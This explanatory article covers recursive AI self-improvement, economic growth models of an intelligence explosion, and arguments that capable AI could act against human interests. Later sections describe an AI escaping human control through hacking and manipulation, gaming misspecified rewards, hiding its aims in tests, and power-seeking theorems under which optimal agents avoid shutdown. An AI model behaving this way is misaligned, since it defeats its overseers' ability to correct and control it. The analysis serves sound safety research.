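# Self-Improving AI and Superhuman Skill in Programming, Research, Strategy and Cyber Security

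## What self-improvement means and which four skills are at issue

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which artificial intelligence (AI) helps build better AI, which is better still at building the next. If this loop runs fast enough, it could cause an intelligence explosion, in which years of AI progress happen in months or less. AI companies now pursue RSI openly. The worry is that RSI could make machines better than the best human experts at programming, research, strategic planning and cyber operations, and that those skills could serve aims that harm people.

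### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, made the classic argument for machine self-improvement in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, the machine could design even better machines, and there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The blog post *Good 1964*, by flyingpenguin, reproduces this one-paragraph argument. Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry,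 and expected ultraintelligent machines to design all the later ones. The paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building the first one early.

By definition, a machine better than people at everything is better than people at designing machines. But one better design doesn't guarantee an intelligence explosion, because the next improvement might be harder to find than the last, and the smarter machine might be only just smart enough to find it. The argument for an explosion therefore needs another premise, which *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) refers to by the philosopher David Chalmers's term, the "proportionality thesis". It holds that, within some class of systems, a given gain in intelligence produces an equal gain in the intelligence of the systems they can design.

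Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, treats self-improvement as a question about returns on investment. He borrows the multiplication factor k from nuclear physics and uses it for the number of further improvements of the same size that each improvement leads to. If k is below 1, the process fizzles out, perhaps because the easy discoveries have already been made. If k is slightly above 1, AI adds gradually to the research of a whole economy, and growth speeds up slowly enough to give people some chance to react. If k is far above 1, a system immediately uses its gains to get better software and more hardware, without waiting for new chip factories. Yudkowsky takes this explosive case seriously mainly because agriculture and science brought people large gains, but nobody could use those gains to get a bigger brain or faster neurons.

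The speed of the feedback loop matters as much as k. In the first nuclear pile, in Chicago in 1942, k was 1.0006 and the reaction doubled every two minutes, because a small share of the neutrons were released late. Yudkowsky notes that without this delay, the same k would have doubled the reaction every tenth of a second. For AI, the corresponding quantity is the generation time, which is how long the loop takes to get from one improved system to the next. Formal models of AI progress use it alongside the returns to research effort (r), which measures whether growth in research labour outpaces the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. If r is above 1, fully automated progress speeds up.

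### From one program to a whole company

Yudkowsky also coined the term "seed AI". The *Seed AI* entry on the discussion site LessWrong describes it as a general AI that repeatedly rewrites its own source code without human intervention, starting from minimal intelligence and reaching or exceeding the human level. Turchin (2018), in *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety*, writes that the program would need a model of itself, access to its source code, the ability to understand and rewrite that code, and a line of reasoning from its final goal to the conclusion that it should improve itself.

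Present systems fit that picture badly. The abilities of a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) lie mostly in its parameters, the numbers set by training, and very little in code that a program could edit. Building a better model usually requires a new training run, with new data, a great deal of compute (the computing hardware and time used to train models, run them and test research ideas) and, so far, human staff. The meaning of RSI has therefore shifted. As Fortune (2026) explains, the term now covers AI models designing and building their successors while people do little of the work. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) adds that the "self" is purely structural, so no individual machine has to improve itself. A model can help a company's researchers train a stronger model, which then helps them more.

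RSI in this sense is a matter of degree. "Full" RSI is the limiting case, which needs no human work. The stages before it are AI R&D automation, in which AI systems take over the research and engineering that produces new AI systems.

### How a frontier model comes into being

In the first stage of training, a very large neural network predicts a very large body of human writing piece by piece, and each error adjusts its parameters a little. Several more rounds of training follow, many of them using reinforcement learning, in which the model tries things and training adjusts it towards whatever scored well. Genewein and colleagues report that these later rounds, often on synthetic tasks and carefully selected data, have begun to use as much compute as the initial training, or more. The parameters stay fixed after training, but the model gains further ability in use from extra computation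 before it answers and from tools such as web search. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a computer, with little human input.

Reinforcement learning depends on a score. Scores are easy to produce for verifiable tasks, which are tasks whose results a computer can check quickly and automatically, such as writing code that must pass tests. They are much harder to produce for research judgement (also called research taste), the skill of choosing which problems to work on, which results to trust and when to give up.

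Both kinds of work go into a new model. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September account of how the company uses its own agents, sorts the work into six phases. If somebody proposes a change to the way a model learns, staff must *decide* whether the idea deserves people and compute that other projects could also use. They then *design* the experiment and its specification, *build* the code and datasets, *run* the training and evaluations, *analyse* the results, and *communicate* them to whoever decides what happens next.

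The scheme comes from *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The paper is modelled on O\*NET, a catalogue of tasks in about a thousand American jobs, and divides the six phases into more than sixty tasks. "Run", for instance, includes watching a training run and fixing it when something goes wrong, keeping large clusters of chips working, and keeping the public service stable. The scheme is meant to stop forecasters from extrapolating whatever is easy to measure. A popular measure is the time horizon, the length of the tasks that a model completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled human. Epoch AI thinks the tests behind it leave out much of real research, such as coordinating five projects at once across a million lines of code with no clear criterion of success.

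Building and running are the easier phases to hand over because much of their output either works or visibly fails. OpenAI found that its researchers' use of agents grew in every category between January and August 2026, with notable growth in technical help and the monitoring of runs, while high-level planning remained a minimal share of the text that agents produced. That small share is limited evidence of who does the planning, since an important decision may take very few words. OpenAI provides stronger evidence by stating directly that its human staff still choose what to work on and which findings to follow up, and that they alone decide whether to scale up, halt or release a system. It also expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the bottleneck. Coding ten times faster could therefore speed up progress by far less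 than ten times.

### Assisting, doing most of the work, doing all of it

"AI does AI research" can mean that AI assists the people doing the research, does most of the work while people supervise, or does all of it.

Epoch AI rates each task on a finer scale, from 0 to 5. At 2, AI speeds up parts of a task that a person drives and reviews. At 3, it does large pieces under close direction, while the person makes the decisions and combines the pieces. Both levels count as assistance. At 4, AI completes most of the task from a high-level request, and a person corrects its course and approves the result. At 5, it does the whole task with little or no human involvement. Epoch AI says the ratings are subjective. Because they apply to individual tasks, the same company can be near 5 in one phase of its work and near 1 in another, and a single figure for how automated a laboratory is would hide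 these differences.

OpenAI's milestones fit the same steps. OpenAI says that by September 2026 it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which handles clearly specified research tasks that a person assigns and directs, some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days. The next goal, for March 2028, is an "automated AI researcher". According to Fortune, that system would set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. OpenAI still describes it as working under human supervision, so it fits the "most of the work" step and falls short of full RSI.

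An intelligence explosion might begin before AI can do every step of research. Epoch AI points out that AI would probably speed research up substantially well before that point. It also concedes that future systems might make progress in ways unlike human research, which a list of human tasks would not capture. For example, agents with better ways to share results might never need to write a memo.

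### Three routes to a better system

What would the AI actually improve? Genewein and colleagues distinguish three mechanisms, each with a parallel in human evolution.

Improving an AI system's code and design corresponds to improving a person's genes. The code and design include network architectures, training methods and chips, and they determine how much capability the system gets from given data and compute. AlphaEvolve, in which language models guide a search through possible programs, has already found new algorithms. AI systems have fast and detailed access to their own code and design, whereas people cannot edit their genes at will.

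Better data corresponds to culture. A model uses computation to produce proofs, software tools or long chains of reasoning, and the next model learns from the results. AlphaZero reached superhuman play in chess, shogi and Go this way, while its underlying design stayed fixed. Search found better moves than the network would have chosen alone, training on those moves strengthened the network, and the stronger network made the next search more efficient. The quality of the data matters, because naive repeated training on a model's own output leads to a plateau or even degeneration.

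Cooperation among many agents corresponds to the division of labour. Specialists use fewer resources for the same result, and the group can use the freed resources for more agents and further specialisation. Cooperation is the most speculative of the mechanisms. Genewein and colleagues observe that today's groups of agents often gain from working in parallel rather than from real specialisation, and they leave open whether cooperation will play a large part. Parallel work alone could still speed up research, even with AI no better than a human researcher, because a company can copy a model perfectly and run many copies at once.

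Every route needs a way to tell whether the new version is better, and this may be the most awkward practical obstacle. Turchin gives the example of chess, where wins and losses are clear, but a programmer must still play more than 10,000 games between the old and new versions to confirm a gain of one per cent. Ready-made tests also begin to run out beyond the human level. Physical limits apply too, since large experiments take time and designing chips faster does not make the factories faster.

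### Bostrom's superpowers and the four skills

The philosopher Nick Bostrom asked in *Superintelligence* (2014) which abilities would matter most to an AI that set out to take control of the world. Such an AI would be misaligned, meaning it pursued aims its developers and users did not intend. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group summary of his chapter on this question, lists six "cognitive superpowers". The table shows the four skills beside them.

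| Superpower | What it would be for | Corresponding skill |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Raising the system's own intelligence | Programming and AI research |
| Strategizing | Reaching distant goals, overcoming opposition | Strategic planning |
| Social manipulation | Escaping human control, winning support | None of the four |
| Hacking | Stealing hardware, money and infrastructure; escaping human control | Cyber operations |
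| Technology research | Military force, surveillance, space transport | Research in the sciences |
| Economic productivity | Making money to fund a takeover | None directly |

Most entries in the middle column are instrumental goals, which are things like resources or continued operation that are useful for almost any final aim. Escape from human control would be an example of loss of control, where people can no longer correct, stop or contain an AI system.

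Bostrom counts a skill as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation. That is close to a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder override everyone else. "Superhuman" ordinarily has a much weaker meaning, which is better than the best human experts at a particular kind of task. An AI that finds software flaws faster than any person is superhuman at finding flaws, but that skill may fall far short of a superpower because the defenders have AI too.

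The computer scientist Ernest Davis doubts that greater intelligence brings greater power. Bostrom had pointed to the small enlargement of the brain that gave humans dominance over other animals. Davis replied, in a review quoted in the *Superintelligence 8* summary, that the much larger enlargement before humans appeared had brought no comparable power. A superintelligent machine might be to people as an elephant is to a mouse, with a much larger brain but no dominance. The objection does not show that a large gain in intelligence would be harmless, but it means that anyone who predicts a gain in power has to argue for it separately for each skill.

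### Why one superhuman skill does not bring the others

Genewein and colleagues reserve the term artificial superintelligence (ASI) for systems that outperform large groups of human experts in virtually every domain. This excludes AlphaGo, which surpassed the best human Go players, and AlphaFold, which is superhuman at predicting protein structures, because neither can do unrelated tasks such as planning a business trip. Genewein and colleagues set a far lower standard for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. They expect even the first AGI to be superhuman at many things, since current models already are.

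Turchin argues that no single number can capture such a profile, and that intelligence is better understood as a distribution of success rates over all possible tasks. Of two systems with about the same average, one might solve ten out of ten moderately difficult problems, while the other might solve nine harder ones and fail badly at the tenth. The reliable system suits a self-driving car, and the erratic one suits a research laboratory, where a single brilliant result can make up for many failures. AlphaGo, for example, played at a superhuman level in the first three games of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol and then lost the fourth badly.

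One reason to expect AI to be uneven across the four skills is that some are quicker to score than others. Programming and some cyber tasks can be scored quickly and automatically, while it may take years to tell whether a long-range strategy was good. An AI's success at programming is therefore poor evidence that it is also excellent at strategy.

The separation may not last, however, because an AI can use some skills to build others. Bostrom gives the example of an AI that is strong at AI research and builds itself the social skills it lacks. Turchin suggests that dangerous self-improvement could start in a system that is good at writing code but has almost no general intelligence. Turchin thinks such a system would be especially dangerous because it could not model people or understand their goals.

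## Mathematical models of AI that speeds up AI research

Once AI systems do AI research, better AI means more research labour, but each improvement is harder to find than the last. Whether progress speeds up depends on which effect is stronger. Most recent models of an intelligence explosion adapt an equation that economists used for these two effects long before anyone tried to automate AI research.

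### The standard model

The economist Charles Jones published the equation in 1995:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, and dA/dt is the speed at which it rises. L is the amount of research labour, and δ (delta) is how productive each researcher is. If the exponent λ (lambda) is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the speed of progress, because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β were 0, a fixed number of researchers could raise A by the same percentage every year. If β is above 0, that percentage shrinks as A rises, and the number of researchers must grow to keep it steady.

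Jones had human researchers in mind. In the AI version, A is the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much research work a given amount of compute yields. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, takes labour to be total compute, C, times this efficiency:

L = C × A

If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can do the work of twice as many AI researchers. Putting C × A in place of L gives

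dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

and dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate:

growth rate of A = δ C^λ A^(λ−β)

The model holds compute fixed because chip factories and data centres take years to build, while a company can use better software almost at once. A is then the only variable on the right-hand side, so the outcome depends on how λ compares with β. If λ is greater, the growth rate keeps rising as A rises. If they are equal, A grows exponentially. If λ is smaller, growth slows because each gain in efficiency adds too little labour to make up for new ideas becoming harder to find. With λ at 0.8 and β at 0.5, each doubling of efficiency raises the growth rate by 23%, and with the values swapped, each doubling lowers it by 19%.

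The literature uses r for two different quantities. Most authors use it for the ratio λ/β, the "returns to research effort", while Ord uses it for the exponent 1+λ−β. Both are above 1 exactly when λ is greater than β, so either can be used to tell whether progress accelerates, but their values usually differ. In the example above, the ratio is 1.6 and Ord's exponent is 1.3. From here on, r means the ratio.

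When r is above 1, A becomes infinite in the equation by a definite date, which is a mathematical singularity. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen. The equation only has to fit for a while, just as exponential growth describes an animal population well until overcrowding sets in.

### Estimates of r and what they would mean

*The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, Epoch AI, 2025) estimates r from the history of three branches of AI research. An r of 1 means doubling research effort doubles software efficiency, and an r of 2 means it quadruples efficiency. Ho and Whitfill used the number of published papers as a stand-in for research effort, and compared its growth with the growth in software efficiency.

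Their central values run from 1.2 to 1.9 and are highest for language models. The uncertainty is large, with 90% ranges of 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision, 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning and 1.07 to 3.21 for language models. Only the range for language models is entirely above 1.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, used these estimates to work out how fast progress could accelerate after full automation. Averaged over the three branches, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, a difference of 0.39. Each doubling of efficiency therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes only 76% as long. For growth to become ten times faster, efficiency must double log₂(10) ÷ 0.39 times, or about 8.5 times. Chan and colleagues assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, which is a recent estimate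 for the efficiency of training. The next would take 3.4 months, the one after that 2.6 months, and nine of them add up to

4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

So after about a year and a half, a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

A λ of 1.40 is odd, because it means doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of progress. Ord's version of the equation limits λ to at most 1. The value of λ matters even if the ratio is right, because the pace of acceleration depends on the difference between λ and β. With λ at 1 and the ratio unchanged, the same arithmetic gives about 23 months.

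A bigger worry is that the calculation assumes r stays constant and no other bottleneck appears. Chan and colleagues discuss four frictions that could slow the loop: diminishing returns, limits on compute and data, tasks that resist automation, and processes that take a long time no matter who runs them.

### Diminishing returns

Fields such as computer hardware, agriculture and drug development have needed more and more research labour to keep progressing at the same rate. The estimates of r already account for this, so the remaining question is how reliable those estimates are.

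Counting papers is a crude way to measure research effort. A count of language papers, for example, misses the computer vision research that contributed heavily to "residual connections", which language models often use. Ho and Whitfill think a broader count that includes academic research might well raise r, since academic research has probably grown more slowly than research at the AI companies. Most estimates also leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, which could mean that the true r is higher.

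Chan and colleagues describe a bias in the other direction. Compute grew rapidly over the whole period, and some software improvements bring large gains only when compute is plentiful. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, is one example, and its gains at low compute are fairly small. If compute stopped growing, the same research effort might achieve less than it did in the past.

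Ho and Whitfill also used a method that doesn't count papers. They estimated continuously compounded annual growth rates at OpenAI from 2022 to 2025 of about 1.1 for software efficiency, 1.3 for compute and 0.85 for staff. They give compute two-thirds of the weight, so total research input grew at about 1.15. That puts r at roughly 0.96, slightly below the threshold for an explosion.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses the same threshold and calls the evidence inconclusive, but recommends preparing for returns high enough to sustain an explosion. The later estimates give little reason to change that assessment.

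### Compute for experiments

AI researchers need compute to test their ideas. If their number grows a hundredfold while the compute for experiments stays fixed, most of them might end up waiting for chips.

How much this matters depends on how well thinking can replace experiments, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If σ is above 1, researchers can make up for scarce compute by choosing and designing their experiments better, and the condition for an explosion is still that λ exceeds β. If σ is below 1, fixed compute caps research output, however many researchers there are. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that an explosion would then require ideas to get *easier* to find as technology advances. They consider this fairly implausible, because human researchers alone could then set off an explosion.

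Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became far cheaper relative to salaries over this period, so they could infer how easily one replaces the other from how the companies changed their mix of compute and staff. In the simplest version of the model, σ was 2.58, which makes compute and staff good substitutes.

Whitfill and Wu then replaced raw compute with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. Those models had grown so much that the price of such an experiment rose faster than wages. With this change, they estimated σ at −0.10. σ cannot be negative in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

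So the same data can support opposite conclusions, and the choice between them depends on whether small experiments show what will work in large models. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small scales. But small tests can also badly understate the value of an idea, as they did with the transformer.

The dataset is also small, with 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was a third of training compute at every company in every year, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite a very different estimate for the same company and year, in which 90% of research and development compute went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. Using the wrong ratio would matter little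 if the true ratio was constant, but Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the estimate based on large experiments could be badly wrong if the ratio changed a lot over time.

In an intermediate case, where σ equals 1, more researchers always help, but they help less if compute stays fixed. Ho and Whitfill calculate that this would cut their estimates of r to a third, which puts all of them below 1. Even the estimate for language models would fall from 1.9 to about 0.6. In my view this is the most serious challenge to the year-and-a-half calculation, because it needs no extreme assumption about experiments.

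Even if research output has a ceiling, that ceiling might be high. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* uses a standard formula in which compute and researchers are poor substitutes for each other. Under this formula, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress only about 30 times faster, which would still fit a decade of progress into four months.

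### Tasks that resist automation

Suppose people still have to do 10% of the work in AI research at human speed, while AI does the other 90% instantly. A project that used to take 100 days now takes 10. Better AI cannot shorten it further, so the speed-up can never exceed tenfold.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives a general formula for this cap. If AI can do a share α (alpha) of research tasks, total research output can reach at most

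L ÷ (1−α)^(1/(1−σ))

where L is human labour and σ now measures how well one research task can replace another. If every task is needed in fixed proportions, σ is 0 and a human share of 10% gives the tenfold cap. At Tadepalli's baseline of 0.61, the cap is about 370-fold, because plenty of one kind of work partly makes up for a shortage of another. The cap also rises as AI takes over more tasks. At a human share of 1%, even the strictest version allows a hundredfold speed-up. How quickly the human share shrinks therefore matters more than its size at any one moment.

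Tadepalli derives two conditions for an explosion. AI must take over new tasks fast enough, or the remaining human work will limit overall progress. It must also become more efficient fast enough, because a fixed stock of chips must be divided among more and more tasks. Each condition has its own version of r, and both must exceed 1.

To estimate how fast AI takes over tasks, Tadepalli uses time horizons measured by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. These horizons have doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Based on how task lengths vary, Tadepalli calculates that each doubling automates about 60% of the remaining human work. Tadepalli then removes the part of this trend that came from growing compute and gets returns of 3.45 for taking over tasks and 1.07 for efficiency.

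Both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 simulations with randomly varied inputs, though Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion. A more reliable finding is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the simulations, so better data on efficiency would resolve the most uncertainty. The figure for taking over tasks may well be too high because it assumes that only length makes a task hard for AI. Epoch AI's criticism that time-horizon tests leave out much of real research applies here too. The model also leaves out compute for experiments.

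### Processes that take time

Training a frontier model can take three months or more, and hiring more researchers does not make the chips run faster. Ord argues that models of self-improvement have neglected training time, which is part of the time between one generation of AI and the next.

In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a simple model in which computing speed doubles in two years and AI researchers running on those computers improve them. After the first doubling, the researchers think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that half a year, and so on. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 4, so in this model infinitely many doublings happen within four years.

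Ord shows that the shrinking delays, rather than the size of the improvements, produce this singularity. If every round takes at least a day, only a finite number of rounds can happen before any given date, and a finite number of finite improvements cannot add up to infinity. But if the rounds shorten as quickly as Solomonoff's, even a small fixed improvement each time is enough. Slower shortening may not be enough, since rounds of 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ of a year and so on add up to an unlimited amount of time. The standard equation does not capture the effect of these delays because it treats every improvement as feeding back instantly.

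Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Growth could plausibly accelerate while AI replaces slow human work, then settle into a very fast but steady exponential, and finally level off as the software approaches its limits. This would still be worrying, because even a constant tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every year.

The delay also raises a problem for the year-and-a-half calculation. By the ninth doubling, efficiency would be doubling in about two weeks, much less time than a current training run takes. For that to happen, either training runs must become much shorter or most gains must come without a new run. Chan and colleagues suggest that developers could keep improving the same model after its initial training. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that better algorithms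 have made training and experiments more efficient, and could keep shortening them. Nobody yet knows how far either approach can go.

Even without long training runs, some research has to happen in sequence. The economist Philip Trammell gives the example of a robot factory in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). No number of engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, build and test one improvement before they can start on the next. Yet in Jones's equation, enough researchers can produce any amount of progress in any amount of time, however short.

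Trammell adds a limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once, which rises as tools for dividing and combining their work improve. If those tools keep up with the number of AI researchers, the standard result holds. If they improve more slowly than the number of AI researchers grows but faster than technology as a whole, an explosion still happens, but later. If they improve more slowly than technology as a whole, automation may raise the growth rate without making it climb indefinitely. AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people, since copies can share code and results without years of training. Trammell expects a large one-time gain from this, but researchers have barely studied how fast the limit would rise afterwards.

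### Wider feedback loops and their present strength

The models so far hold compute fixed. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption and adds two more feedback loops. Advances in one field of research help other fields, and a richer economy can fund more research. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead to a singularity within six years. Tasks that resist automation do not change this result if automation spreads fast enough. The simulation shows that weak loops can combine into a strong one, but it assumes full automation of software research, so it is not evidence that such automation is near.

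To estimate how strong the software loop is now, Cunningham and colleagues multiply the returns to research effort, the effect of software efficiency on AI capabilities, and the effect of capabilities on research effort. If the product exceeds 1, progress sustains its own acceleration. They set the returns at 1 because software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capabilities on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, and put the effect of efficiency on capabilities at 6.5. For the product to reach 1, each additional point on the index would have to raise research effort by 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%.

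They estimate the actual gain at about 9% per point. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit to engineers. Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold gain in productivity, which is about 9% for each of the 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would put the loop even further below the threshold. But 9% is an average over the period, and the gain per point has probably been rising. Chan and colleagues conclude that newer systems are likely approaching the threshold.

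Crossing this threshold would not guarantee a lasting explosion. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which AI rapidly improves the parts of the process it is good at and then stalls on the rest. For example, if a piece of low-level code runs at 50% efficiency, perfecting it can at most double its speed.

These papers are not fully independent of each other. Parker Whitfill is an author of three of them, and many of the calculations reuse the same few estimates of software progress.

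### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that the case for an intelligence explosion rests on implausible assumptions about growth. Sustained, accelerating growth would be extraordinary, he argues, so the claim that it will happen needs unusually strong evidence. Thorstad points out that ideas get harder to find, that a single bottleneck can hold back a whole process, and that hardware faces physical limits. He adds that exponential growth in computing power has often brought only linear gains in performance, as in chess.

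Each of these points has at least a partial answer in the growth models. The growing difficulty of finding new ideas rules out an explosion only if research labour grows too slowly to compensate, and r measures whether it does. Bottlenecks may cap the speed-up far above today's pace, and the cap rises as AI takes over more tasks. Physical limits must end the process eventually, but Ord notes that capabilities could grow by many orders of magnitude first.

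The point about linear gains depends on the choice of scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so a linear rise in a program's rating is also an exponential rise in its odds of beating a fixed opponent. Ord's observation weakens Thorstad's argument, but it equally weakens any argument that treats an exponential curve on a benchmark as a sign of an explosion.

Thorstad's demand for strong evidence is harder to meet. Estimates of r fall on both sides of 1, and all of Ho and Whitfill's estimates fall below 1 after a plausible correction for fixed compute. The models show that an explosion is possible under assumptions nobody has ruled out. That is a good reason to investigate and prepare, but it falls well short of showing that an explosion is likely.

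### Efficiency is not intelligence

In the standard model, AI systems become cheaper to run and therefore more numerous, but not necessarily smarter. Ord calls the result an "efficiency explosion", or more precisely a "labour explosion", and says that an actual intelligence explosion has yet to be modelled.

The difference matters because adding researchers may not make up for their lack of ability. Tadepalli points out that the standard model implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Ho and Whitfill similarly note that even infinitely many copies of GPT-2, an early language model, would arguably have little effect on the world. If a more intelligent system is worth far more than a larger number of weaker ones, the standard model understates what AI could do. Ord sees the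 model as something of a lower bound because AI could work on its own intelligence as well as its efficiency.

But intelligence might be harder to improve than efficiency. Ho and Whitfill note that intelligence has plausibly grown much more slowly than effective compute, so measuring progress by intelligence would lower r. Chan and colleagues allow for more capable systems by assuming that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to training efficiency, but they call this assumption potentially questionable. Tadepalli treats better-than-human research judgement only as an efficiency gain on existing tasks, so the model cannot represent an explosion driven by superhuman judgement.

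There is also no agreed scale for measuring intelligence. Even an infinite time horizon would only mean that an AI system could do the kinds of tasks in the test with perfect reliability, however long they were. It might still learn slowly from new experience or lack creativity. Cunningham and colleagues consider a similar split between narrow and broad capabilities. AI systems could improve rapidly at optimising algorithms, where results are easy to check, but much more slowly at the work that matters to the wider economy.

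## Arguments that very capable AI could act against human interests

Growth models describe how fast AI might improve but don't cover what the improved systems would do. Very capable AI could lead to harm in three main ways. A misaligned system might pursue aims of its own. The people who control a capable system might use it to escape the checks on their power. Or AI might change the world faster than laws, defences and institutions can adjust, even if nobody intends any harm. The arguments for these three rest on different assumptions, so an objection to one may not apply to the others.

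### How training can produce the wrong aims

Nobody can write down everything people care about as a score, so developers train AI on a score that stands in for what they want, and the AI learns whatever raises that score. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) describes several cases of this "reward misspecification" in simple systems. One agent had to water tomato plants, but its score fell as it saw more dry plants, so it learned to put a bucket over its head. Another had to stack a red brick on a blue one. Its score depended on the height of the red brick's top when the agent let go, so it learned to stand the red brick on end and let it fall.

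An AI can learn the wrong aim even from a sensible score, because two different aims may earn the same score during training. One agent learned to open chests with keys. In new settings with plenty of keys, it collected the keys and ignored the chests. Researchers call this "goal misgeneralisation".

Developers may not notice such errors. They cannot yet reliably read a system's aims from its parameters, and a system with aims its developers would object to would have a reason to behave well in tests. When people score a system's behavior, training also rewards behavior that looks good to them, even if they are mistaken.

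Some misalignment is therefore almost certain, but most of it would be harmless. Thorstad's example is a system that gives slightly too much weight to people drinking green tea. An argument that misalignment would be catastrophic needs a much larger error, such as a system that gives almost no weight to people keeping control of their future, or one that gives another goal so much weight that it overrides everything else.

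### Instrumental goals

A mistaken goal matters more if almost any goal gives a capable system the same reasons to resist people. Stephen Omohundro argued for this in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), as did Bostrom in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). Bostrom's "instrumental convergence thesis" is that some intermediate goals make success more likely for a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He lists preserving oneself, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. For example, an AI whose only goal is to calculate digits of π has a reason to acquire more computers, because it could then calculate more digits, and a reason to avoid being switched off, because it could then calculate none.

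Bostrom combines this with the "orthogonality thesis", which holds that any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. If both are right, people can't count on a very intelligent machine to share their values, but they can predict some of what it will seek. The argument doesn't assume that the machine hates people or is conscious. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) make the same point in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, but they claim only that resources and continued operation could become useful to a system, depending on its objective and the constraints around it.

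### What the power-seeking theorem proves

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, expressed part of this argument mathematically. They consider an agent that moves between a finite number of states, each with a reward. An "optimal policy" is a plan that collects as much reward as possible. They ask which moves are optimal for most ways of assigning the rewards.

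Suppose an agent must choose between two doors. The first leads to permanent shutdown. The second leads to a room from which the agent can reach any one of three other end states and stay there. The agent cares only about the long run, so it wants the end state with the highest reward. Rewards of 4, 3, 2 and 1 can be assigned to the four end states in 24 different orders. Shutdown has the highest reward in six of them, and in the other 18 the best end state is behind the second door. An agent with randomly ordered rewards will therefore avoid shutdown three times in four, even though none of the rewards is for survival itself.

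The theorem generalises this count. Suppose one set of long-run outcomes contains a copy of another, meaning that relabelling the states turns the smaller set into part of the larger one. Suppose also that these outcomes share no states with the agent's remaining alternatives. Then, for any initial rewards, at least as many reassignments of those rewards favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. The theorem does not guarantee the example's ratio of three to one. Shutdown tends to be the less favoured option because it is a single state with no way out. In Pac-Man, for instance, most reward functions favour staying alive, even though most of them look nothing like the game's own scoring.

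Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals:

POWER(s) = (1−γ)/γ × average of [V\*(s) − R(s)]

V\*(s) is the most reward an agent can collect starting from state s, and R(s) is the reward for being in that state. γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, is the weight the agent gives later rewards, and the average is over possible reward functions. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1 and γ is close to 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. The room behind the second door has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three such numbers.

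More power does not always make a route better. Turner and colleagues give a counterexample in which one route has a power of 3/4 and a second has 2/3, yet the first is optimal for only a third of random reward functions. The first route leads to three end states, but the second reaches two of them more directly.

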